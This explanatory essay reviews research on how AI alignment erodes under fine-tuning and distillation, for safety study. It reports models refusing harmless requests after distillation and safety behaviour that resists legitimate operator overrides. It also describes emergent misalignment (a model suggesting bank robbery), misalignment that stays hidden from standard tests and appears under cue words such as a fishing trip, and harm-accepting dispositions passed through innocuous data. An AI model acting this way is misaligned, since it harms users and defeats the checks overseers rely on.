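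The examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, such as sorting items into categories, where the model would normally have written a paragraph. None concerned safety. If the council's old letters are much terser than the assistant's usual style, they might do more damage than longer, chattier letters would.

Bach and colleagues could limit the harm by leaving such examples out. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved refusals best but taught the new tasks slightly less well.

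### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general explanation of why safety training wears off so easily. It treats a language model as a program for compressing data. The higher the probability the model gives the next word, the fewer bits it takes to record that word, so a model that predicts a dataset well can be used to compress it into a small file. "Compression" here refers to how well the model fits its data, not to making the model smaller.

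In the theory, one model compresses three datasets together: a very large one for pre-training, a much smaller one for alignment, and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning. Each dataset is represented as a tree whose branches are the possible next tokens, each labelled with the share of responses that follow it. A model of limited size captures the tree only down to a certain depth. The tree for the combined data is an average of the three trees, weighted by dataset size. Ji and colleagues assume that the datasets are independent and that the shares in each tree follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. They call the second assumption the theory's main limitation.

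Under Ji and colleagues' theorem, as the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the other two worsens at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If there is 1,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both, and the softer spring stretches further. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so the smaller alignment dataset corresponds to the softer spring.

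The proportion is right, but the theorem is wrong about direction. Suppose the model already fits the first two datasets together as well as it can. A very small change then leaves the total loss almost the same, just as a short step from the bottom of a valley hardly changes one's height. So

*N*₁ × (rise in loss on pre-training data) + *N*₂ × (rise in loss on alignment data) ≈ 0,

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the two datasets. If the fit to one gets worse, the fit to the other must get better. (In Ji and colleagues' own formulas this sum is exactly zero when the third dataset is vanishingly small. Their proof has both fits worsening because it drops a term as large as the result.)

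If the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, fine-tuning that improves the fit to pre-training data by 0.001 bits per token worsens the fit to alignment data by 1 bit per token. Fine-tuning on data closer to the alignment data does the opposite. The difference in size therefore explains why the fit to alignment data can worsen so much more than the fit to pre-training data, but whether it does depends on which of the two the new data resembles. A council's archive is more like ordinary text than like safety training data. Developers also train on datasets one after another, not all together, so the latest data has more influence than its size suggests.

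### Two tests of elasticity

Ji and colleagues tested whether undoing alignment is easier than advancing it. They fine-tuned pre-trained models on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They collected the copies' answers to new prompts, then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones.

Going back gave a lower training loss than going forward in all 27 comparisons. For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 trained on Alpaca, training the third copy to imitate the first gave a loss of 0.1666, and training the first to imitate the third gave 0.2346. For the same model trained on safety conversations, the losses were nearly the same, at 0.2845 and 0.2883. The comparison is also imperfect because the two directions use different answers, and a less trained copy's answers may be easier to predict.

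The other test measured how quickly training wears off. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (either favourable film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, fell faster under a little negative training, and ended up lower. The fall then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pre-trained behaviour. If this holds generally, a developer can't make good conduct last just by adding more examples of the same kind.

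The pattern also appeared when training used negative reviews first and positive ones afterwards. So elasticity does not favour bad conduct as such, and a bad disposition added late should also wear off easily.

Bach and colleagues found some support for the idea that models move back towards their pre-trained state. Llama 3.1's predictions were closer to those of its pre-trained version after fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients than after fine-tuning on examples with mid-sized gradients (a divergence of 0.51 against 0.68, where zero means identical predictions). But the large gradients had only a modest tendency to point back towards the pre-trained weights, and only in the last layer.

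### Opposite effects of scale

When Ji and colleagues repeated the test with negative data on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models lost the effects of their training faster at first, even though larger models had withstood more random noise. More pre-training had the same effect in TinyLlama, a small open model with copies saved at several stages.

Both findings can be true, because training changes a model along the directions that matter, which random noise mostly misses. Large models also generally learn more from each example, including examples that reverse what they learned before, which would make them easy to misalign as well as easy to align.

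A compressed model might therefore lose its refusals sooner than the original under weight rounding, but later under fine-tuning. That is a guess, because Ji and colleagues compared three separately pre-trained models and did not compress any of them. They also trained the models towards the opposite of the desired behaviour, which is a harsher test than training on something unrelated.

### Narrow data that changes the whole character

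In the cases so far, fine-tuning has weakened one kind of behaviour, but it can also change how a model behaves in areas the training examples didn't cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that the model became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 examples for each. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Plausible-sounding wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurd advice.

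To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at any moment. Of the 2.1 million features, one that they called the toxic persona stood out. It was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other important features were related to sarcasm.

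Their explanation is that a character who gives bad advice about everything makes every bad answer in the training set more likely. Strengthening that character lowers the loss on all 6,000 examples, and the model already has the character from pre-training. Reinforcement learning on wrong answers had a similar effect, although a grader only scores answers and gives the model no example to copy. Wang and colleagues took this to suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, much as one would expect from the argument about easily specified switches.

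Later work supports this explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found comparable features in four open models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning did not create them. Fine-tuning might instead damage a model's ability to keep its characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to distinguish this from a simple change of character.

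How far a trained persona spreads beyond the subject of its training seems to follow a regular pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed the persona inside that subject and outside it. On a suitably stretched scale, the results for different training settings, and for Qwen and Llama models of various sizes, lay roughly on one line. Gentler training reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the persona. Training only the later layers worked better, because unsafe behaviour stayed strong within the subject but spread less beyond it.

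These results both support and weaken the compression claim. A model appears to have something like a character that governs its conduct across many subjects, and a few internal features can represent it. That is close to what the claim means by "simple". But because so much conduct depends on so few features, training a model on bad advice about brakes can change its conduct across all those subjects.

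### Easy reversal, and what it may hide

The change is easy to reverse, at least on the usual tests. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, in 35 small steps. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to insecure code, worked almost as well and lowered the score to 0.5%.

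This result may support the idea of a basin of attraction, since a little good data of almost any kind brought the model back, though not completely. Some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps, and the model trained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suspect that unrelated data mostly stops the bad habit from spreading but doesn't remove it. They also caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

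Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that misalignment can remain after further fine-tuning on good examples. They trained GPT models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The models could pass the standard questions and still give malicious answers when a prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, a format that resembled the original training. Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers in the coding format were misaligned.

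The cue doesn't have to be technical. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

This is a measurable form of Gillen's objection, because the fault disappears from the tests but still appears when a user mentions fish. Dubiński and colleagues add that the good data reduces the overall rate of misbehaviour, even under the cue, so it is worth having.

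Preventing the change looks more promising than reversing it. At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues presented *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, which compares four ways to protect a model while a customer fine-tunes it. Mixing in general examples worked best, provided developers chose examples that were much more or less predictable to an aligned model than to a misaligned one. Another ICML paper, *BLOCK-EM*, describes a method that stops fine-tuning from strengthening a fixed set of harmful features. It reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at its new task, but the misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.

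### Dispositions that resist later training

If alignment wears off because it is trained late and on little data, developers could try building it in during pre-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and gave one of them extra documents, about 1% of its data, in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well. Before any further training, this model chose the misaligned option in 9% of written scenarios, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After both models had the same post-training and were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 9% for this model and 34% for the ordinary one.

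The advantage also persisted through later harmless fine-tuning, but it did not prevent emergent misalignment. Not everything from pre-training persists, however. Tice and colleagues gave another model extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, and after post-training it behaved better than the ordinary model. If models always reverted to their pre-training, it would have behaved worse. Perhaps a model that has seen plenty of bad conduct can more easily learn what to avoid.

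The best time to start is uncertain. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents in the last 10% of pre-training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried starting points from the beginning to 60% of the way through, then fine-tuned the models on school arithmetic. Starting 20% of the way through did well both before and after this fine-tuning.

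Other evidence of durability is less direct. *Open Character Training* (2025) reports that models kept to their character better when they had trained on their own reflections about it as well as through distillation, rather than through distillation alone. But it tested whether they stayed in character after an out-of-character reply earlier in the conversation, not after more training. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes safety behaviour as selectively sticky, because further fine-tuning made some decisions harder for a legitimate operator to override. This kind of durability can therefore work against doing what the people in charge want.

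The most relevant experiment, in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), separates refusals from something closer to values. The researchers inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of the pre-training documents, with an assistant commenting on each text in light of a written constitution. Some models with 3 billion weights were trained on these reflections throughout pre-training, others only near the end, and others never. All then had the same post-training.

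Minder and colleagues tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one, an AI discovers that somebody faked the trial results for a life-saving drug, and must choose between reporting this and hiding it so that patients can keep taking the drug. The models that had seen the reflections from the start chose the risky option less often, and they ranked truthfulness and justice above other values. Models that saw them only near the end did no better on the dilemmas than models that never saw them, though they were at least as good at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

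The next round of fine-tuning used 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. Compliance with plainly harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early training gave no clear protection. Scores on the dilemmas and the constitution also fell in every model, but the models with early training still scored higher than the others. They also scored higher when Minder and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the models' activity, which destroyed refusals in all of them.

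This is the best evidence so far that something like intent can outlast refusals, so a falling refusal rate may exaggerate how much good intent a model has lost. But the early models started out ahead, so they may have kept their lead without losing less. The dilemmas measured the probability a model gave to each of two ready-made options, not what it would do when left to act. The advantage on the dilemmas also appeared only when post-training used answers in the same character as the reflections.

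The difference between the early and late models came from when the reflections were introduced in training, and perhaps from how many subjects the models were learning about at the time. Simplicity can't explain the result, because the models learned from exactly the same reflections about the same constitution, whose values took the same number of bits to describe in both cases. The amount of data can't explain it either, though the spring analogy suggests it would.

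When Minder and colleagues added 3,000 safety examples from the earlier post-training to the chemistry data, refusals returned to their original level in every model and most of the damage to values disappeared. This remedy is easy for a developer who has kept the examples, but a council that downloads a finished model usually gets only the weights.

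## Distillation: what a student learns from its teacher

Pruning, rounding and fine-tuning change the weights of an existing model. Distillation leaves the teacher's weights unchanged and trains a second model, the student, on the teacher's outputs. Suppose Ana's teacher is a large assistant with eleven copies of the weight that makes it helpful. The student learns only from the assistant's answers, which would be the same with one copy, so it may end up with one copy or thirty. Ana would therefore have to measure how much noise the student's good conduct withstands, even if she had already measured this for the teacher.

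Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that two students can nearly match the same teacher's outputs and still differ in how fast they learn from further training. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another, of the same design, on English only. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model until the outputs nearly matched. One student started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. When they later trained the teacher and both students on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster than the other two models.

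### What the student has to match

In ordinary distillation, the student trains on answers generated by the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers itself and is trained to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each next token, so it also learns how to continue from its own mistakes. Developers have to choose how to measure the distance between the two models' probabilities, and this choice can change how the student behaves.

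*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) compares scoring an answer as a whole with scoring each token separately. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests. A student with 1.7 billion weights that learned from whole-answer scores refused nearly all of them. Token-by-token scoring did not cause this excessive refusal.

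Whole-answer scoring penalises every later disagreement with the teacher, so it favours openings that the student can already continue as the teacher would. Strauss and colleagues prove that it acts as if the teacher's probability for each next token *v* were multiplied by e^(−*D*(*v*)) and rescaled, where *D*(*v*) measures how far the two models' continuations diverge after *v*. Suppose the teacher starts a helpful answer 80% of the time and an apology 20% of the time. The student cannot yet finish the helpful answer as the teacher would, so *D* is 5 after that opening, but it can finish a stock apology, so *D* is 1 after that one. The weights become 0.8 × e^(−5) ≈ 0.005 and 0.2 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.074, so training pushes the student towards apologising about 93% of the time. A student too small ever to finish the helpful answer well could keep apologising that often.

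The choice of distance also affects whether a student learns something it hardly ever does. Strauss and colleagues tested this with programming interfaces that came out after the student's release. The student learned them from the teacher when trained with forward KL divergence, but struggled with two common alternatives because they have very little effect on tokens to which the student assigns low probability. If a student almost never warns the council about missing foundations, training with either alternative could leave it that way even if the teacher always gives the warning.

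### A capacity budget

Even with a well-chosen objective, a small student may lack the capacity to learn everything its teacher shows it. One condition for intent to survive a round of distillation was that it lower the loss a lot for each bit it occupies. The invented numbers below illustrate how a disposition with a short description can fail to meet that condition.

| What the student could learn | Bits needed | Loss saved | Saved per 1,000 bits |
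|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition that matters in 1% of examples | 8,000 | 40 | 5 |
| Skill | 100,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Disposition that matters in 20% of examples | 8,000 | 800 | 100 |

When the disposition matters in 1% of examples, the skill reduces loss ten times as much per bit, so an ideal learner acquires the skill first. With room for only 100,000 bits, it would never acquire the disposition, even though the disposition is less than a twelfth as long as the skill. When the disposition matters in 10% of examples, the two reduce loss equally per bit, and at 20% the learner acquires the disposition first. At 1%, the disposition would have to shrink to 800 bits to match the skill. The order therefore depends on both the disposition's length and how often the training examples call for it.

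Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found this sort of competition in models they trained from scratch. They mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into ordinary web text and trained models with 70 million weights. When biographies made up a quarter of the mixture or less, the models memorised almost none of them. Above about 30%, the models began to memorise them steadily. At 20%, accuracy remained near zero even after the researchers extended the training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Larger models began memorising at a smaller share of biographies.

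Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem, in which a model uses its limited capacity for whatever reduces loss most per bit. It learns the biographies only once they reduce loss more per bit than the next improvement on web text. Rewriting the facts more compactly helped the models learn them, as did using fewer biographies so that each appeared more often. The experiments tested facts and a few reasoning tasks, not dispositions, but they suggest that a slightly smaller student might lose something entirely instead of learning a slightly worse version. According to the theory in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026), a low-capacity student learns only the part of its teacher's knowledge it can represent, however much the data reveal.

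Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, predict a threshold for refusals as well, using a model borrowed from statistical physics. If *R* is the share of ordinary requests a model answers and *S* the share of harmful ones it refuses, they measure its ability to tell the two apart by

*K* = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)) + ln(*S*/(1 − *S*)).

Making a model more cautious raises *S* and lowers *R* but does not change *K*. In published data from another group, *K* stayed near 3.47 as the threshold for refusing changed. A model with that *K* could answer 85% of ordinary requests and refuse 85% of harmful ones. If its developers made it refuse 95% of harmful requests, it would answer only 63% of ordinary ones.

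Each smaller student starts with a lower *K* than its teacher, and the teacher's example raises it. In the simplest case, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones survives any number of rounds if the strength of the teacher's influence is greater than the share of *K* that each student lacks at the start. Otherwise *K* falls to zero, and the last student in the chain refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. If the students have a strong tendency of their own to answer or refuse, the outcome can also depend on the first teacher's *K*. Du and colleagues checked their formula for *K* against data but have not tested the prediction about repeated rounds.

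### Imprinting

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) provides the best evidence that dispositions pass from teacher to student. Tang and Yen trained two teachers from the same model, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, on 22 short first-person scenarios that each end in a decision. One teacher learned to continue the scenarios by accepting a risk of harm to people, and the other by avoiding it. They tested the models on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between its objective and somebody's safety. The original model avoided harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. The teachers' knowledge, ability to follow instructions and refusal rates did not change significantly.

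The teachers then answered science and mathematics questions drawn from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, and only to questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Tang and Yen trained three students on these answers, each with 7 or 8 billion weights and each from a different model family. The table shows how often two of the students avoided harm after this training.

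| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 28.0% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 |

The teachers differed by 31.4 points, so these students reproduced 88% and 75% of the gap after training only on correct answers to science questions. The third student, Ministral 8B, showed the same order with a smaller gap. Nearly all the students also got better at the kind of question they had trained on, so they gained competence along with the teacher's disposition.

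To find out how science answers could carry a disposition, Tang and Yen looked for places where one teacher had written a token and the other would have preferred a different one. These tokens made up about 2% of the text and were mostly ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of training reduced the gap to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.5 for Granite, while leaving out the same number of other tokens made little difference or widened it. The students still learned the science about equally well. But a good part of the gap remained, so other parts of the text must also have carried the disposition. Having another model paraphrase all the answers did not remove the effect either.

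The budget example therefore needs a qualification, because a disposition that seems to matter in hardly any of the training examples may still affect the choice of words in most of them. The student then lowers its loss a little on each of those examples by adopting the disposition, even though a human reader would think they were only about science.

On-policy distillation had a similar but smaller effect. The students wrote their own answers to 6,943 questions, and the teachers only scored them. Students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm 7.4 and 9.1 points less often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher.

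Tang and Yen made a second set of teachers from a Mistral model with 24 billion weights, and transfer from these was weaker. Ministral's results kept the expected order, but Granite's were nearly the same whichever teacher it learned from. Tang and Yen did not find out why. Refusals of harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, even with the Qwen teachers, so someone who checked only the students' refusal rates would probably have missed the change.

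Something closer to intent than a refusal is passed into models a quarter of the teacher's size, which is encouraging for the compression claim. However, the bad disposition passed on as readily as the good one and was hard to remove. Training on examples of preferred answers made the students of the harm-accepting teacher more careful, but they still avoided harm less often than students of the original teacher with the same extra training (39.3% against 52.1% for Qwen2.5). Ordinary fine-tuning on safety data made the students much less careful, and every student that received it avoided harm less than 8% of the time.

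The harm-avoiding students' behavior looks partly like general caution rather than kindness, because they also passed up the useful option more often when only property was at risk. The students were also finished models with billions of weights, learning from a few thousand answers, so they had room for both the science and the disposition. The experiment shows that a student can learn a disposition from its teacher, but not that the disposition would take priority over skill in a student without room for both.

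### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Tang and Yen were building on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers, then train a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "owl" more often than it did before training. Researchers have also used chess moves instead of numbers, as *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes.

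Weakened refusals can also pass from teacher to student this way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed the refusal direction in two teachers to varying degrees and had each answer 1,000 harmless questions. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92 of 100 harmful requests. Its student, trained only on the harmless answers, complied with 60, compared with 6 for a student of the unmodified teacher. The Llama 2 students kept refusing until their teacher complied with 94 of the 100 requests, at which point the student complied with 25.

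König and colleagues used students that were copies of their teachers, which seems to matter. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates subliminal learning on seven further tasks and reports that it occurs when the student shares the teacher's original weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models than within one. A smaller student cannot have the same weights as its teacher, so number lists would probably carry little of the teacher's character to it. Ordinary prose seems to carry more, since Tang and Yen's students mostly came from different model families than their teachers.

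The training method may matter just as much. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) links the effect to LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Preferences for animals passed to the student best when the add-on's rank, the number of independent patterns it can combine, was middling. They did not pass at all when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50.4% of the time under the prompt used in training and 12.9% of the time under an empty one. König and colleagues also trained add-ons of this kind, so their results may not apply to a developer who trains all of a student's weights.

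Even when a student picks up a trait from its teacher, the trait may change. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers 30 favourite colours and found that a student's preference for a similar colour sometimes grew more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. Nobody has repeated this with motives, but "what people want" and "what people will reward" are at least as close as two similar colours, so a student might learn the second from a teacher that aims for the first.

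### Safety lost through harmless data

Distillation can also weaken good conduct that the student already had. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, took small chat models that their makers had trained to refuse harmful requests and distilled larger models from the same families into them. They used Dolly, the collection of ordinary instructions that weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, and presented it either as plain text or in the chat format, which marks who is speaking. The table shows the share of harmful requests each student complied with on the test where its safety deteriorated most.

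| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Meanwhile, the students became better at following instructions, so here competence rose while good conduct fell, the reverse of what the compression claim predicts. The teachers were safety-trained models too, but they had almost no reason to refuse ordinary instructions. In terms of the budget, refusing mattered in close to 0% of the examples, so a student lost nothing when it stopped refusing.

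The teacher may cause little of the damage. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the same students on Dolly's own answers in the chat format, without a teacher, Gemma complied with 53.2% of the requests and Qwen2.5 with 31.9%, about as many as after distillation. Only Llama did clearly worse with a teacher. Their follow-up casts doubt on their conclusion that the student's format causes most of the damage, because compliance rose by no more than 2.3 points when only the student used the chat format and the teacher saw plain text.

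Distilling refusals directly can make a student less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three models on the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts. After training, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% in a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, and from 5.7% to 8.3% in a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. A Llama model showed no significant change. All three also got worse at school arithmetic, by between 5 and 8 points.

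About a third of o1-mini's answers carefully discussed borderline subjects, such as the history of a war, instead of simply refusing. Removing these answers reduced the harm and made two students safer than they had been at the start. Perhaps the students had learned from these answers to discuss such subjects, but not where to stop. Judging where to stop probably takes more competence than giving a stock refusal, so a small student could fail to learn it.

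The small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are a well-known example outside the laboratory. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that R1 had a training stage with a dedicated safety reward, but no such stage is documented for the small models, which learned from about 800,000 of its outputs. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that, in every safety test, the distilled model it examined was less safe than the model it was built on. Results were milder on Chinese-language tests, where *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that six distilled models refused slightly less often than the models they were built on but also gave slightly fewer harmful answers.

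The training method seems to matter more than whether a model is distilled. *aiXamine* (2026) compared R1's distilled models with Cogito models, whose developer uses a method named after Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification. On the same Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights, Cogito training improved resistance to malicious prompts, while distillation from R1 made it collapse. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, Cogito training reduced resistance moderately, and distillation from R1 reduced it almost to zero. The comparison is only weak evidence about Christiano's scheme itself, because the two training methods differ in their data and much else.

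### Copying the teacher's mistakes

A student that imitates its teacher closely may copy the wrong things. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained more than 4,000 small networks on images, sounds and text to find out what students learn from their teachers. They compared each student with networks trained on the same data without a teacher, and with networks whose "teacher" assigned equal probability to every answer. On images and sounds, the networks with this uninformative teacher often scored best, so higher accuracy after distillation doesn't prove that a student has learned anything from its teacher.

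When the students did come to resemble their teachers, it was mainly in their errors. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, distillation raised agreement with the teacher by up to 10 points where the teacher was wrong and by little more than 2 where it was right. Mason-Williams and colleagues also altered a teacher so that it made one specific mistake, and its student copied it.

Part of this imbalance is unavoidable. Suppose a network trained without a teacher already agrees with the teacher on 95% of the questions the teacher gets right and on 40% of those it gets wrong. Distillation can then add at most 5 points of agreement on the correct answers but up to 60 on the errors. Beyond what it could have learned from the data, a student gets only what is peculiar to its teacher. This includes the teacher's mistakes and could also include an unusually strong intent to help.

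The researchers then varied the student's width from 10% to 100% of the teacher's. As width increased, agreement with the teacher on correct answers grew about 2.4-fold, while agreement on errors grew more than fivefold. Narrow students therefore picked up much less of what was peculiar to the teacher. If that holds for dispositions, a heavily compressed student would inherit fewer of its teacher's odd faults, but also less of any good intent that the training data alone did not teach. However, these models only predicted the next character of a play, which is very different from having intentions.

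### Making a behaviour harder to undo

Developers sometimes try to make a model unlearn a dangerous ability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. The usual methods stop the model from showing the ability, but a few steps of fine-tuning bring it back. Lee and colleagues used distillation to make unlearning harder to reverse, since a student doesn't inherit its teacher's weights. They applied three of the usual methods to their small models, suppressing Korean in one set-up and multiplication and division in another, then distilled each model into a fresh network with random weights. The students behaved like their teachers but relearned the suppressed subject far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never studied it.

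Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the teacher's weights and repairing them by distillation. If θ stands for the weights and *N* for random noise, the damaged network is

(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*,

where α sets how much of the old network to discard and β the strength of the noise. More damage costs more computation to repair and leaves less of the old ability behind. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

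A developer might hope to remove a bad disposition in the same way, by training it out of the teacher and then distilling the teacher into a new network. That could work if the teacher's answers no longer carry any trace of the disposition, but Tang and Yen's science answers show how hard such traces are to see. The method can also remove good traits. If the teacher would have stood up for the council in an emergency that the training questions never mention, the student won't necessarily do the same.

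Most developers distil into a small model that has already been pre-trained rather than a fresh network, so their student is like Lee and colleagues' formerly bilingual one. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied students that had learned to reason about safety from larger models, and found signs that old habits had survived alongside the new reasoning. A student's internal activity was closer to that of the same model before distillation when it gave an unsafe answer than when it gave a safe one. Even when a student's first answer to a question was unsafe, it often answered safely in more than half of eight attempts, so the new disposition was present but unsteady.

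Some stability can pass to the student with the right teacher and method. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a teacher with 1.7 billion weights that had learned about safety during pre-training. After further fine-tuning, attacks on its same-sized student succeeded only 5.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any student in the comparison. The low rate required both the safety-pretrained teacher and on-policy distillation. Two larger Llama students, with 3 and 8 billion weights, also withstood fine-tuning better than the alternatives, though attacks on them succeeded nearly 12% of the time. None of the students was smaller than the teacher, so the result doesn't show whether this resistance survives compression.

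### Student size

The compression claim is about what happens as the student shrinks. Pathmanathan and Huang come closest to testing it, because they measured both safety and general ability in six students with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They paired the students with teachers of various sizes and trained each student on the teacher's reasoning about harmful requests, using only examples that passed a check by a separate safety model.

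Larger teachers gave safer answers, but their students were not consistently safer. Weak teachers more predictably reduced their students' competence. When the 14-billion-weight student learned from a teacher with 1.5 billion weights, its scores on arithmetic and general knowledge fell by about half. These results show that safety and competence can respond differently to the same teacher. They don't show which of the two a student loses first when its capacity is limited, because the students came from separately pre-trained models with different behaviors, and the training targeted only safety.

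In a direct test, Tang and Yen's two teachers would answer the same mixture of questions, and researchers would train a separate set of new students on each teacher's answers. All the students would share one design, in five or six sizes from the teacher's own down to a hundredth of it. At each size, researchers would record the students' science scores and the gap in harm avoidance between the two sets. They would run the experiment on three mixtures, with harm at stake in 1%, 10% and 20% of the questions. If simplicity protects a disposition, the gap should persist in all three mixtures at sizes where the science scores have already collapsed. If protection depends on loss saved per bit, the gap should disappear early in the 1% mixture as the students get smaller, and late in the 20% mixture.
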